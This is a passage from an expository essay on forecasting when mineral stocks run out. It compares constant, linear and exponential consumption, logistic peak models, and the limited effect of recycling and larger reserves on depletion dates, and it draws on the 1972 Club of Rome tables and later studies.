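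None of these works includes dates for linear growth, so the linear column below comes from putting their stocks and growth rates into the formula.

| Stock | Growth rate | $r \times s$ | Constant | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 1972 reserves | 4.1% | 0.45 | 11 years | 9 years | 9 years |
| Copper, 1972 reserves | 4.6% | 1.7 | 36 years | 23 years | 21 years |
| Chromium, 1972 reserves | 2.6% | 11 | 420 years | 145 years | 95 years |
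| Chromium, five times reserves | 2.6% | 55 | 2,100 years | 365 years | 154 years |
| Coal, 1972 reserves | 4.1% | 94 | 2,300 years | 311 years | 111 years |
| Copper, crustal content | 2% | 2.5 million | 124 million years | 111,000 years | 736 years |

The third column, the growth rate times the static index, shows in advance how much the choice between linear and exponential growth will matter. This product is the proportion by which consumption will have risen when the stock runs out under exponential growth. If it is below 1, consumption less than doubles by then, and the stock lasts at most 6 percent longer under linear growth. When the product is 10, the stock lasts about 50 percent longer under linear growth, and when it is 100, nearly three times as long.

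Six of the 19 minerals in the 1972 table have a product below 1: gold, silver, mercury, tin, lead and zinc. For these, the size of the stock mattered far more than whether growth was linear or exponential. Copper was similar in 1999. By IIED's figures, its reserves would last 28 years at constant use, 22 years at 2 percent exponential growth and 18 years at 5 percent. The linear formula gives 23 and 19 years at the same growth rates.

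The choice of growth path becomes important when the stock is large, which is also when the forecast extends furthest into the future. Replacing reserves with a larger, more realistic stock therefore makes the date depend much more on how consumption grows, and there is little evidence about that so far ahead.

### How much a larger stock adds

If consumption is constant, doubling a stock doubles the time until it runs out. For a stock that is already large compared with consumption, doubling it multiplies that time by about 1.4, the square root of two, if consumption grows linearly. If consumption grows exponentially, doubling such a stock adds one doubling time of consumption, which is $\ln 2/r$, or roughly 70 years divided by the percentage growth rate. Twice as much copper in the crust would last 249 million years at constant use and about 158,000 years with linear growth. With 2 percent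 exponential growth it would last 771 years, only 35 years more than the existing amount would last.

This is because, when consumption grows exponentially, people use more in each doubling period than in all the earlier periods combined. One more doubling period therefore roughly doubles the total used, however long people have been mining.

Under exponential growth, enormous differences in stock size therefore produce much smaller differences in how long the stocks last. Aluminium's static life in IIED's table of crustal content is 89 billion years and nickel's is 1.8 million, about 50,000 times less. At 2 percent growth, their lifetimes are 1,065 and 526 years. The coal, oil, natural gas and uranium that Nachtrieb and Smith list would together last about 115 years at 3 percent growth. Adding deuterium, which holds more than twenty million times as much energy, extends the supply to 680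 years.

Exponential growth also makes large errors hard to notice, because they change the depletion date relatively little. IIED's table shows a static life of 9.4 million years for lead, but its own figures for stock and production give 94 million. Correcting this tenfold error extends the time to depletion at 2 percent growth only from 607 to about 723 years. IIED's crustal figure for nickel is probably a thousand times too low, as the previous section explained. A thousand times more nickel would last a thousand times longer at constant use, but only about 345 years longer at 2 percent growth.

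The dispute over copper deposits in the previous section also matters much less if consumption keeps growing exponentially than if it levels off. The estimate by Arndt and colleagues was about nine times the stock implied by Henckens's figures. If consumption grew by 2 percent a year indefinitely, the larger stock would last only about a century longer than the smaller one. With constant consumption, it would last about nine times as long.

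With exponential consumption, the date a mineral runs out is much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the size of the stock. The 1972 table lists low and high growth projections for chromium of 2.0 and 3.3 percent a year, which give 112 and 82 years. For copper in the crust, raising growth from 2 to 5 percent shortens the time to exhaustion from 736 years to 313. At 2 percent growth, the stock would have to be nearly 5,000 times smaller to run out in 313 years.

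Nachtrieb and Smith write that the time to depletion is inversely proportional to the growth rate. This is nearly true for deuterium, where a fivefold increase in the growth rate shortens the time by a factor of 4.6, but it is a poor approximation for ordinary mineral stocks. Doubling the growth rate of chromium consumption to 5.2 percent cuts the time from 95 years to 60, whereas inverse proportionality would cut it to about 48.

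### Consumption in the final year

A long exponential forecast needs a check that has nothing to do with geology. The equation for the area can be rearranged to show how fast mines would be working at the end:

$$C_0e^{rT} = C_0 + rS$$

The final rate of consumption equals the starting rate plus $r$ times the entire original stock. For chromium, that is 1.85 million tonnes plus 2.6 percent of 775 million, or about 22 million tonnes a year. This is twelve times the 1970 level, which is not absurd after nearly a century of industrial growth.

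The same check shows that the 736-year figure for copper is absurd. The crust contains about 1,500 trillion tonnes of copper, and mines would extract 2 percent of it, or 30 trillion tonnes, in the final year. That is about 2.5 million times the world's production in the late 1990s. Mines would have to process 2 percent of the crust that year, more rock than the top kilometre of all the continents contains. Half of the crust's copper would still have been in the ground 35 years earlier.

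The figure of 736 years is a correct solution to the equation, but it is not useful for predicting when copper might become scarce. It does show that 2 percent growth cannot last that long, however much copper there is. The growth would have to stop much earlier, possibly for reasons unrelated to exhaustion.

The linear path also becomes implausible, though more slowly. Its final rate is the starting rate multiplied by $\sqrt{1 + 2as}$. For copper in the crust, consumption would reach 27 billion tonnes a year after 111,000 years, or 2,230 times the late-1990s level. Even constant use for 124 million years is an implausible forecast, since our species has existed for only a few hundred thousand years.

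The deuterium forecast also fails because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith calculated that, at 3 percent growth, this heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 330 years, when only a tiny fraction of the deuterium had been used. People would not survive to use up the rest by year 680.

The check can also reveal arithmetic mistakes. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, a speaker in the House of Commons in June 1869 put the country's coal at 100,000 million tons. Citing Jevons, he said that on present trends Britain would in about a hundred years use the equivalent of all its coal every year. But Jevons had calculated that total consumption over 110 years would equal the stock, and the speaker mistook this total for annual consumption. At 3.5 percent growth from 83.6 million tons a year, annual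 consumption at the end of that period would be about 3,600 million tons, less than 4 percent of the stock.

### Misleading labels and tables

The word "linear" causes much of the confusion in this subject. *The Limits to Growth* first defines linear growth in the usual way, as growth by a constant amount in each period. But it later says that growing consumption will exhaust chromium reserves in 95 years, and not in 420 "as the linear assumption indicates". There, "linear" describes how the stock falls when consumption is constant. A reader who remembers the earlier definition could easily conclude that chromium would last 420 years if consumption rose by the same amount each year, when the correct figure is 145.

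Tarler's (2015) thesis on the economics of mining in space, *The Theory of a Heliospheric Economy*, uses "linear" in yet another sense. It contrasts an optimistic view, in which growth is "linear", with a pessimistic one, in which growth is exponential. Its table has columns for growth of 2, 5 and 10 percent a year, and another headed "Exponential". For aluminium, the 2 percent column shows 1,107 years and the exponential column shows 31. Switching from linear to exponential growth therefore appears to make aluminium run out more than a thousand years sooner.

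In fact, both dates assume exponential growth. The 1,107 years come from yearly compounding at 2 percent, and the continuous formula gives 1,096. The 31 years are from the 1972 table, which used growth of 6.4 percent. More importantly, the first figure counts all the aluminium in the crust and the second only known reserves. Calculating all four combinations with the continuous formula separates the two effects:

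| Aluminium stock | 2% exponential growth | 6.4% exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Known reserves in the 1972 table | 55 years | 31 years |
| Crustal content | 1,096 years | 361 years |

At the growth rate used in the 1972 table, the aluminium in the crust would last 361 years instead of 31. Lowering the growth rate to 2 percent would add another 735 years, for a total of 1,096. If consumption grew truly linearly, by 2 percent of the starting level each year, the aluminium would last about 4 million years.

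Some figures in Tarler's exponential column also belong to other minerals. He lists 60 years for copper, but in the 1972 table that is the figure for cobalt, and copper's is 21. He lists 111 years for cobalt, which is the 1972 figure for coal.

Mistakes of this kind are often easy to find, because growth in consumption can only make the date earlier, so the exponential index cannot exceed the static index. Dartmouth College's online transcription of the 1972 table gives platinum a static index of 13 years and an exponential index of 47. At 3.8 percent growth, an exponential index of 47 years corresponds to a static index of about 130, so the transcription has evidently dropped a zero. Mercury has 13 years in both columns, but its consumption was growing by 2.6 percent a year, so the formula gives an exponential index of 11 years.

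A deeper problem with Tarler's pessimistic scenario is that it combines two separate assumptions. It assumes that consumption grows exponentially and that markets "will not necessarily correct for depletion", meaning that prices may not rise in time to reduce consumption or encourage new supply. Tarler gives a sensible reason for the second assumption, which is that Russia keeps the size of its palladium reserves secret, so buyers and mining companies may not see a shortage coming.

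Whether the market responds to scarcity does not depend on how consumption grows. In a market that works well, consumption can rise by a constant percentage for decades and then level off when the price goes up. Consumption can also stay constant while buyers and sellers ignore a shrinking stock until the final year. None of the three formulas contains a price, so the constant, linear and exponential dates all leave out market correction. Calling linear growth the optimist's view is therefore misleading, because many optimists accept that consumption may grow exponentially for a long time but expect prices to change its course before the stock runs out.

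## Choosing a growth path for consumption

The formulas in the previous section give a depletion date for a chosen growth path, but they do not help a forecaster choose the path. Most forecasters start with past production, look for a pattern and extend it.

### Testing past production

A forecaster can tell linear from exponential growth by checking whether the yearly increase was steadier in tonnes or as a percentage. A constant increase in tonnes becomes a smaller percentage of the growing total each year, while a constant percentage requires larger and larger increases. Linear growth makes a straight line on an ordinary graph, and exponential growth makes one on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies production by the same factor.

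World zinc production was 479,000 tonnes in 1900, and USGS puts it at 12.7 million tonnes in 2019. (For some years before 1943, the figures count smelter output and not mine output.)

| Period | Average yearly addition | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 33,000 tonnes | 3.0% |
| 1950–1970 | 166,000 tonnes | 4.8% |
| 1970–1980 | 49,000 tonnes | 0.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 120,000 tonnes | 1.9% |
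| 1990–2000 | 162,000 tonnes | 2.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 207,000 tonnes | 2.0% |

The result of the test depends on the starting year. Over the whole period, growth in zinc production looks exponential, at 2.8 percent a year. The average yearly increase in tonnes was nearly five times larger after 1950 than before, while the average growth rate fell only from 3.0 to 2.6 percent. If the forecast starts from 1950, a straight line fits better. Production rose by about 166,000 tonnes a year until 1970 and 148,000 tonnes a year from then until 2019, but the growth rate dropped from 4.8 to 1.7 percent. From 1980, growth again looks exponential, at a steady 2 percent a year.

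For a large stock, these choices change the depletion date by decades. Identified zinc resources equal 146 years of production at the 2025 rate. They would last 58 years if production grew at its 1900–2019 percentage rate, and 68 years at its percentage rate since 1980. If production instead rose by 153,000 tonnes every year, the average annual increase since 1950, they would last 94 years.

A single unusual year at either end of the period can also distort the calculated growth rate. Zinc production grew by 2.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1950, but by 6.4 percent a year between 1932 and 1950, because the Depression had cut output almost in half by 1932. Averaging several years at each end, or fitting a line to all the years, reduces this problem.

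Linear and exponential growth are indistinguishable over short periods. Paths that both begin with 2 percent growth take about 20 years to move 6 percent apart, which is as much as zinc production fell in 2020 alone. Since 2019, production has grown by only about 0.4 percent a year. This could be a pause or the start of a long plateau, and six years of data are not enough to tell which.

### The growth rates projected in 1972

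Forecasters can also adjust past growth for changes they expect. *The Limits to Exponential Growth*, the chapter of the 1972 Club of Rome book with the table of reserve lifetimes, used growth rates projected by the US Bureau of Mines. The Bureau gave a low, an average and a high rate for each mineral. IIED lists actual production growth from 1975 to 1999. The last two columns below show how long the 1972 reserves would have lasted with exponential growth at the average projected rate and at the actual rate.

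| Mineral | Projected growth (low to high) | Actual growth, 1975–1999 | Lifetime at projected rate | Lifetime at actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 6.4% (5.1 to 7.7) | 2.9% | 31 years | 47 years |
| Coal | 4.1% (3.0 to 5.3) | 1.1% | 111 years | 297 years |
| Iron | 1.8% (1.3 to 2.3) | 0.5% | 93 years | 158 years |
| Lead | 2.0% (1.7 to 2.4) | −0.5% | 21 years | 28 years |
| Zinc | 2.9% (2.5 to 3.3) | 1.9% | 18 years | 19 years |
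| Silver | 2.7% (1.5 to 4.0) | 3.0% | 13 years | 13 years |

Eleven minerals appear in both sources. Only silver grew faster than the average projection, and nine grew more slowly than even the low projection. The zinc series above gives growth of only 1.3 percent a year between 1975 and 1999, which suggests that zinc fell further short of the projections than the table shows.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the Bureau, which projected total use, while IIED's figures are for newly mined material, whose use grows more slowly than total use if recycling increases. For zinc, at least, the Bureau expected growth to slow after the postwar boom but underestimated by how much. Production had grown by 4.8 percent a year over the previous two decades, and the Bureau projected 2.9 percent.

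The error hardly affected the dates for zinc and silver, but for coal it made a difference of 186 years.

### Population, income and saturation

To judge whether past growth will continue, a forecaster needs to know what caused it. Consumption of a metal equals population, times income per person, times the amount of metal used per unit of income. Its growth rate is roughly the sum of the growth rates of these three factors. If population grows by 1 percent a year and income per person by 2 percent, while metal use per unit of income falls by 1 percent, consumption grows by about 2 percent.

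Population growth explains less than half of past growth in consumption. In the century to 2013, the population grew about fourfold, or 1.4 percent a year. Production of pig iron and manganese grew about twentyfold, or 3 percent a year, so use per person grew about fivefold.

Metal use per unit of income tends to rise while a country industrialises and fall once it is rich. In the interview that KIVI republished, Henckens said that richer people spend more of their money on health care, tourism and theatre, for example. He added that a car costing 100,000 euros does not contain ten times as much material as one costing 10,000.

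A second reason for the slowdown is saturation. People want metal for the buildings, vehicles and machines it goes into, and they need only so many of these. Vidal, Le Boulzec and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling the Demand and Access of Mineral Resources in a Changing World*, describe how annual use of basic materials such as steel and cement levels off when yearly income reaches about $15,000 per person, then eventually declines as the stock in use approaches its limit. They put the average limits at about 0.7 light vehicles, including cars, and 90 square metres of building per person.

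Suppose that a country adds 0.4 tonnes of steel per person to its stock every year until it has 10 tonnes per person, and that steel products last 40 years. Once the stock is complete, the country needs only about 0.25 tonnes per person a year in the long run, to replace what wears out. Its steel consumption therefore peaks and then falls, even though iron ore has not run out.

World consumption combines countries at different stages of development. Vidal and colleagues attribute its rapid growth in 1950–1970 to construction in today's rich countries. Growth then slowed because those countries were approaching saturation and no large poor country was industrialising rapidly. It sped up again when China industrialised in the late 1990s. Zinc closely followed the first part of this pattern, as its growth fell from 4.8 percent before 1970 to 1.6 percent between 1970 and 2000, but it sped up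 only slightly afterwards.

In their computer model, which divides the world into nine regions, Chinese consumption falls between 2030 and 2050 while India's and later Africa's rises. By 2100, world demand for steel and cement is four times the present level, and demand for aluminium is six times. These increases correspond to average growth of 1.7 and 2.2 percent a year over 80 years. World consumption can therefore still grow a lot while consumption in some countries levels off, provided that India and Africa complete their economic development this century, as the model assumes.

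Some models use the simplifying assumption that metal demand rises linearly with world income. Vidal and colleagues object that this relationship is based on too short a period and conflicts with the history of rich countries, where demand levelled off as incomes kept rising.

### Growth that stops at a set year

A simple way to include saturation is to let consumption grow exponentially until a certain year and then hold it constant. Henckens assumed 3 percent growth until 2050, starting from 2010 figures. He chose 2050 because he expected that by then, further income growth in developing countries would no longer require more metal.

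If growth at rate $r$ lasts $m$ years, mines extract $(e^{rm} - 1)/r$ times the first year's consumption in that period. Afterwards they extract $e^{rm}$ times as much each year as at the start. For a stock with static index $s$, the time to exhaustion is

$$T = m + \frac{s - (e^{rm} - 1)/r}{e^{rm}}$$

This applies if the stock outlasts the growth period. If the stock runs out sooner, consumption never levels off and the ordinary exponential formula gives the depletion date.

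With 3 percent growth from 2010 to 2050, $r$ is 0.03 and $m$ is 40. The growth period uses up 77 years' worth of the original consumption, and by its end consumption is 3.3 times as high. A stock with a static index of 100 has 23 years' worth left in 2050, which lasts another 7 years:

$$T = 40 + \frac{100 - 77.3}{3.32} \approx 47 \text{ years}$$

The stock would last 46 years under unending exponential growth, so the levelling off makes almost no difference here. With a static index of 1,000, the levelling off extends the stock's life from 114 years to 318.

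| Consumption from 2010 | Static index 100 | Static index 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 3% exponential growth until 2030, then constant | 60 years | 554 years |
| 3% exponential growth until 2050, then constant | 47 years | 318 years |
| 3% exponential growth until 2070, then constant | 46 years | 197 years |
| Linear growth, 3% of the 2010 level each year | 55 years | 227 years |
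| 3% exponential growth without end | 46 years | 114 years |

If consumption grows exponentially until 2050 and then stops growing, the larger stock lasts longer than if consumption grows linearly forever. For a stock of this size, when growth ends matters more than whether it was linear or exponential before then. But the end date is largely a guess. Vidal and colleagues expect consumption in India and Africa to keep rising after 2050, and if growth ended in 2070 instead, the stock would run out 121 years sooner.

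Production since 2010 provides a partial check on the growth rate. Zinc production was 12 million tonnes in 2010 and would have reached almost 19 million in 2025 at 3 percent growth, but it reached only 13 million. If the calculation restarts in 2025 with what remains of the same stock, and again assumes 3 percent growth until 2050, the exhaustion date for zinc moves from 2090 to about 2117.

### Logistic curves

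In Henckens's scenario, growth ends because people need no more metal. In a logistic curve, it ends because the mineral is running short. Hubbert used such a curve for American oil, and Riondet, Suchet and colleagues (2022), in *Applicability of Hubbert model to global mining industry*, applied it to 20 elements. Write $Q$ for the total mined so far and $K$ for the total that people will ever mine. Annual production is then

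$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = \frac{Q}{\tau}\left(1 - \frac{Q}{K}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a number of years that sets the pace. While $Q$ is a small fraction of $K$, the term in brackets is close to 1 and production grows exponentially at a rate of $1/\tau$. Growth then slows, and production peaks when mines have extracted half of $K$. If they had extracted $Q_0$ by year $t_0$, the peak comes in the year

$$t_{peak} = t_0 + \tau \ln\left(\frac{K}{Q_0} - 1\right)$$

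The early part of the curve looks so much like exponential growth that it contains little information about $K$. For copper, Riondet and colleagues found a $\tau$ of about 31 years, so growth begins at 3.2 percent a year. Mines would take 74 years to go from 1 to 10 percent of the eventual total, while annual growth would slow only from 3.2 to 2.6 percent. Ordinary ups and downs in production easily hide such a small change. Almost any total above the one calculated from reserves fitted the copper data about equally well, although a stricter standard of fit narrowed the range considerably.

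The predicted peak for gold varies widely depending on how the total is set. Riondet and colleagues got an early peak when they fixed the total using reserves. When they instead fitted the total by computer, the best fit had a $\tau$ of 60 years and a total 60 times what mines had extracted by 2019, which puts the peak in the 2260s.

Using reserves to set the total also conflicts with zinc's production record. Riondet and colleagues list 545 million tonnes mined by 2019 and reserves of 250 million, for a total of 795 million. Mines passed half of that total in about 2007, so production should have been falling since then. Instead it rose from 10 million tonnes in 2006 to 13 million in 2025.

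As with exponential growth, a larger stock delays the date only a little. If $K$ is much larger than past production, doubling it postpones the peak by $\tau \ln 2$, the time production takes to double in the early years. *Assessing maximum production peak and resource availability of non-fuel mineral resources* estimated peaks for 47 minerals and found that doubling even the most optimistic figure for conventional lithium resources delayed the peak by less than two decades. In the Club of Rome's chromium model, doubling the reserves lengthened the period of use only from 125 to 145 years.

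Riondet and colleagues conclude that the curve is "not a forecasting model" on a global scale. They treat the peak date as a limit on how long present trends can continue. By then, either production will fall or one of the assumptions will have failed, but the curve does not show which. This reading is sensible, but it still requires an estimate of $K$, and the historical data do not provide a good one.

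### Peaks that did not last

One method for estimating $K$ uses only production data. Dividing the logistic equation by $Q$ shows that annual production as a share of cumulative production should fall in a straight line as cumulative production increases. The line reaches zero when cumulative production equals $K$. Under exponential growth, the share stays constant.

In *Peak Nothing*, the geochemist James Rustad (2011) made this plot for 17 raw materials and found that many had followed a falling line for a while and then left it. In 1990, the lines for bismuth and phosphorus implied total production barely larger than what mines had already produced. The same was true of platinum, cobalt, germanium and tellurium in 1995, and of manganese, molybdenum and zirconium in 2000. Production of all nine then began to grow exponentially or faster. For oil, the trend of the 1970s implied a total of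 700 to 900 billion barrels, but the trend after the early 1980s implied about 2,000 billion.

A period of flat demand is enough to produce a misleading line. If mines produce the same amount every year, annual production falls as a share of cumulative production because the cumulative total keeps growing. A straight line that matches this decline reaches zero at twice the cumulative total to date, so the forecaster would conclude that half the mineral was gone, however much was in the ground. Vidal and colleagues warn of the same mistake with steel, whose slower growth between 1970 and 2000 was caused by demand but could have been mistaken for a sign of depletion.

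Resilience's *A note on Hubbert’s hypotheses and techniques* advises against using Hubbert's method to estimate ultimate reserves before production has peaked. The method can still be unreliable after a peak. American oil production followed Hubbert's curve past its peak, but later rose to new records when companies began extracting unconventional oil that he had not included in his total. Gold production had four peaks in the twentieth century.

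Some peaks do last, but for reasons unrelated to geology. Riondet and colleagues found that strontium production had peaked before 2020. It probably fell because people stopped buying televisions with cathode ray tubes, which contained strontium.

Rustad's plots show that a trend lasting ten or twenty years is poor evidence of where the limit is. He acknowledges that his results do not show that minerals are inexhaustible. A logistic curve predicts exponential growth in the early decades, so a return to such growth is compatible with a distant limit.

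Researchers still project imminent peaks. In December 2025, Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues wrote in *The Physics of Sustainability* that people extract 56 elements and that most will reach peak production before 2100. They expect phosphorus and rare earths to peak within decades, and possibly copper in 30 to 50 years, and say that cadmium and selenium have probably peaked already. Their paper collects peak years from earlier works instead of fitting its own curves. One of these is the work by Riondet and colleagues, which shares an author with the 2025 paper.

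The new paper is therefore not independent evidence, and it makes more confident claims than one of its main sources. Riondet and colleagues classed cadmium among the elements whose production had started growing again after a pause. Rustad found no sign of a limit in the production history of rare earths. Halloy and colleagues argue more convincingly that growth in material use has to end eventually. They also think climate change, waste and species loss are often more urgent than depletion, and this part of their case for using less does not depend on the peak dates.

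### Lithium and other fast-growing metals

Projecting past growth into the future is hardest to justify for metals whose use has only recently begun to grow quickly. Vidal and colleagues report that production of rare metals, which are used in electronics and other advanced technologies, has grown by about 10 percent a year since 1990, compared with 2 to 5 percent for ordinary metals. They calculate that lithium demand will be noticeably higher if the world limits warming to below 2°C than under a less ambitious energy scenario.

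Consumption of these metals depends heavily on energy policy and technology, so forecasters usually give several paths for it. The International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* does this for 37 minerals, with three main scenarios and 11 cases that vary the technology.

Very high growth rates often come from a small starting point. Some low-carbon scenarios have lithium demand for vehicles and electricity rising more than a thousandfold between 2000 and 2050, but these uses barely existed in 2000. Such growth slows when the new technology has replaced the old one. If electric cars went from a fifth of new cars to all of them, the number of car batteries sold each year would rise fivefold, assuming total car sales stayed the same. At 10 percent growth a year, that would take 17 years. After that, battery sales could grow only as fast as car sales, unless each car needed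 a bigger battery.

Continuing the same growth rate for a century gives an impossible result. Halloy and colleagues put lithium extraction at very roughly 10 kilograms a second, or about 300,000 tonnes a year. At 10 percent annual growth, extraction would increase almost 14,000 times in a hundred years, to about 4 billion tonnes a year. That single year's extraction would be dozens of times the 80 million tonnes of lithium resources that Riondet and colleagues list.

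Manufacturers may also stop needing a metal long before it becomes scarce. When the price of cobalt rose from $55,000 to $83,000 a tonne between March 2017 and February 2018, battery makers looked for ways to use less of it or none. Engineers did the same with rare earths after the supply crisis of 2011. In *Future mineral demand*, Christmann, Ayuk and colleagues expect demand for newly mined minerals in general to keep growing exponentially. But they consider it impossible to forecast demand to 2050 for lithium, cobalt, rare earths and several other minor metals, because the batteries, magnets and semiconductors that use them are likely to change too much by then.

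## Allowing for recycling and substitution

To turn a projection of metal consumption into a projection of mining, a forecaster has to subtract the metal that manufacturers get from scrap. Metals do not disappear when people use them, so net use of a resource can be considerably less than gross use, as the economist Joseph Stiglitz noted in a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979).

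### How much demand scrap can meet

Suppose products last $L$ years and recyclers recover a share $\rho$ of the metal in them when people throw them away. This year's scrap then depends on how much metal went into products $L$ years ago. If demand has grown exponentially at rate $r$, it was $e^{-rL}$ times today's level at that time. Scrap therefore meets a share

$$\sigma = \rho e^{-rL}$$

of today's demand, and mines have to supply the rest.

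If demand grows 3 percent a year and products last 30 years, the products scrapped today were made when demand was 41 percent of its present level. Even if all their metal were recovered, mines would still have to supply the other 59 percent, because the amount of metal in use in buildings, vehicles and machines keeps growing.

The scrap share stays the same from year to year, so mining grows by 3 percent a year, just as demand does. Mining 59 percent as much has the same effect on the date as a stock 1.69 times as large, and under exponential growth a larger stock adds little time:

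$$\frac{-\ln(1 - \sigma)}{r} = \frac{-\ln 0.593}{0.03} \approx 17 \text{ years}$$

This is the delay for a stock that is large compared with annual demand. For a smaller stock, it is shorter.

Grosse (2010), in *Is recycling "part of the solution"?*, derived the same result with yearly compounding. He concluded that recycling can slow depletion significantly only if demand grows by less than 1 percent a year and recyclers recover more than 80 percent of discarded metal. The formula contains no such threshold, so any cutoff for when recycling is worthwhile depends on how much a few extra decades matter. With 90 percent recovery and products that last 30 years, recycling delays depletion by 110 years if demand grows by 1 percent a year, 34 years at 2 percent and 15 years at 3 percent.

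Mine production figures already exclude recycled material, so a forecaster who starts from them should not subtract present recycling again. Recycling changes the forecast exhaustion date only if the recovery rate changes. Grosse estimated that the world recovered 62 percent of discarded steel in 2007, and that this delayed the exhaustion of iron ore by about 12 years. At 3.5 percent growth, raising recovery to 90 percent would add only seven or eight more years.

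### Recycling under constant and linear growth

If demand is constant, products reaching the end of their lives contain as much metal as new ones need, so recovering a share $\rho$ of that metal meets the same share of demand. With 90 percent recovery, mines supply a tenth of demand and the stock lasts ten times as long as it would without recycling.

Under linear growth, the scrap share starts low and climbs towards $\rho$, because the yearly increase becomes small compared with total demand:

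$$\sigma(t) = \rho\left(1 - \frac{aL}{1 + at}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the yearly increase in demand as a fraction of its starting level. If $a$ is 3 percent, products last 30 years and 90 percent of the mineral in them is recovered, scrap meets 9 percent of demand at the start, 47 percent after 30 years and 70 percent after 100 years.

The table applies these assumptions to a stock equal to 1,000 years of total demand at the starting level.

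| Recovery from old products | Constant demand | Linear growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 years | 227 years | 114 years |
| 50% | 2,000 years | 307 years | 122 years |
| 90% | 10,000 years | 568 years | 129 years |
| 100% | No exhaustion | 1,111 years | 131 years |

Perfect recovery makes the stock last almost five times as long under linear growth, but only 15 percent longer under exponential growth. This is because demand under linear growth always exceeds scrap by the same tonnage, equal to thirty yearly increases in demand. Mines have to supply only this difference, which here is 90 percent of the first year's demand.

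Grosse overlooks part of this difference. He says the reasoning that 80 percent recovery seems to make a 100-year stock last 500 years is correct if consumption is constant, falling or growing linearly. For exponential growth of 3 percent and products that last seven years, he correctly calculates only 135 years. But with linear growth starting at the same rate, the stock would last about 234 years, not 500, because material can be recycled only after products are discarded and the tonnage that must still be mined keeps growing.

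When demand levels off after a period of growth, the supply of scrap catches up with demand about one product lifetime later. Grosse considered a case where steel production grows by 3.5 percent a year until 2050 and then stays constant. In that case, all the steel recycled in the twentieth century would save only five years' worth of iron ore at the rate of use after 2070. The exhaustion date therefore depends far more on recovery rates after demand levels off than on past rates.

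### Chromium with complete recycling

The Club of Rome's 1972 book included a case in which recycling prevents any loss of chromium after 1970. Demand growing at 2.6 percent a year would still exceed supply after 235 years, compared with 95 years without recycling.

The 235-year figure matches the time annual demand would take to grow from 1.85 million tonnes to 775 million tonnes, the size of the original reserves. Manufacturers would then need all of that chromium every year, so each year's products would have to be scrapped and recycled in time to make the next year's. Even with perfect recycling, the reserves would run out in year 117 if products lasted 30 years, and around year 149 if they lasted ten.

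If demand grew linearly by 2.6 percent of its 1970 level each year, and products were perfectly recycled after 30 years of use, mining would stay at 78 percent of 1970 demand. The reserves would then last 538 years, instead of 145 without recycling.

With perfect recycling, manufacturers could keep using chromium after the ore ran out. All 775 million tonnes would be in circulation, and if products lasted 30 years, manufacturers could use an average of about 26 million tonnes a year indefinitely. This average is 14 times the amount used in 1970, but it could not grow.

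### Recovery rates and recycled shares

Published recycling rates measure two things. The end-of-life recovery rate, $\rho$ in the formula, is the share of metal in discarded products that recyclers recover. The recycled share of supply is the part of current production that comes from scrap. It is lower when demand is growing, because today's scrap comes from products made when production was smaller.

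In 2007, steelmakers produced 1,345 million tonnes of steel and recyclers collected 479 million tonnes of scrap, so the recycled share was 36 percent. Grosse assumed that steel stays in use for 17 years on average, so the recovery rate compares the 2007 scrap with the 770 million tonnes produced worldwide in 1990, which gives 62 percent. If the scrap included factory offcuts, the recovery rate from old products was lower.

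For lead, the recycled share was 51 percent at about the same time. Grosse assumed a seven-year life, since about 80 percent of lead goes into batteries, and calculated a recovery rate of 64 percent. With a ten-year life, the same data would imply 71 percent, so the accuracy of these rates depends on the estimates of how long products last.

Wernick, Herman and colleagues (1997), in *Materialization and Dematerialization*, put the "recovery rate" of lead in the United States at over 70 percent of demand. Despite its name, this figure is a recycled share, because it is measured against demand.

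The recycled share can fall even if recyclers are doing no worse. In China, recycled steel fell from 23.5 percent of steel production in 2000 to 20.1 percent in 2004 as production grew very rapidly. Factory offcuts can raise the share even when no old products are recovered. *On the materials basis of modern society* (Graedel, Harper and colleagues, 2013) describes China's nickel in 2005, when more than ten times as much entered use as left it. Most of the nickel recyclers handled was manufacturing scrap.

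Lead is an example of how growth in production limits the effect of recycling on mining. In the 1980s, world lead production grew by about 0.7 percent a year, and a recovery rate of around 45 percent was enough to stop mine output from growing. Recovery later rose to 64 percent, but total production began growing by 3.4 percent a year, and from 1995 mine production grew just as fast.

### Where the metal is lost

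Lead is unusually easy to recycle because batteries are easy to separate from other waste. Lead in paint and petrol is practically impossible to recover, and manufacturers have largely stopped adding it to them. Wernick and colleagues report that 30 percent of the industrial minerals Americans consumed in 1990 were dispersed in the environment during use. According to the Club of Rome's book, Americans recycled only 18 percent of their mercury.

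Alloying causes another kind of loss. A turbine blade or a computer chip contains many metals, often in tiny amounts. These are expensive to separate, and they contaminate whatever they are melted with. If stainless steel is melted with ordinary steel scrap, the chromium remains in the metal but no longer prevents rust. The steel counts as recycled, but the next stainless product still needs new chromium. *Sustainable metals*, a 2024 article, calls most recycling today "downcycling", meaning that the metal comes back less pure and less useful.

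The physicist Robert Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, points out that the second law of thermodynamics does not rule out unlimited recycling of a scarce metal such as platinum, provided that enough energy is available. Some writers have argued from the same law that recycling cannot save a civilisation from running out of metals. The practical obstacle is the cost of collecting and separating the metal. Reck and Graedel (2012), in *Challenges in Metal Recycling*, recommend collecting more discarded products, designing them for easier recycling and using modern separation methods more.

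Even modest losses add up over repeated recycling. At 64 percent recovery, a tonne of lead shrinks to 107 kilograms after five rounds, which take 35 years if each product lasts seven. At 90 percent recovery, 590 kilograms would remain.

### Replacing scarce metals

The American engineer H. E. Goeller and the physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in the 1970s that society could replace most scarce materials with abundant ones. They called the coming period the "age of substitutability". *Age of substitutability*, a 1975 lecture version of the argument, has a subtitle about what people would do when the mercury ran out.

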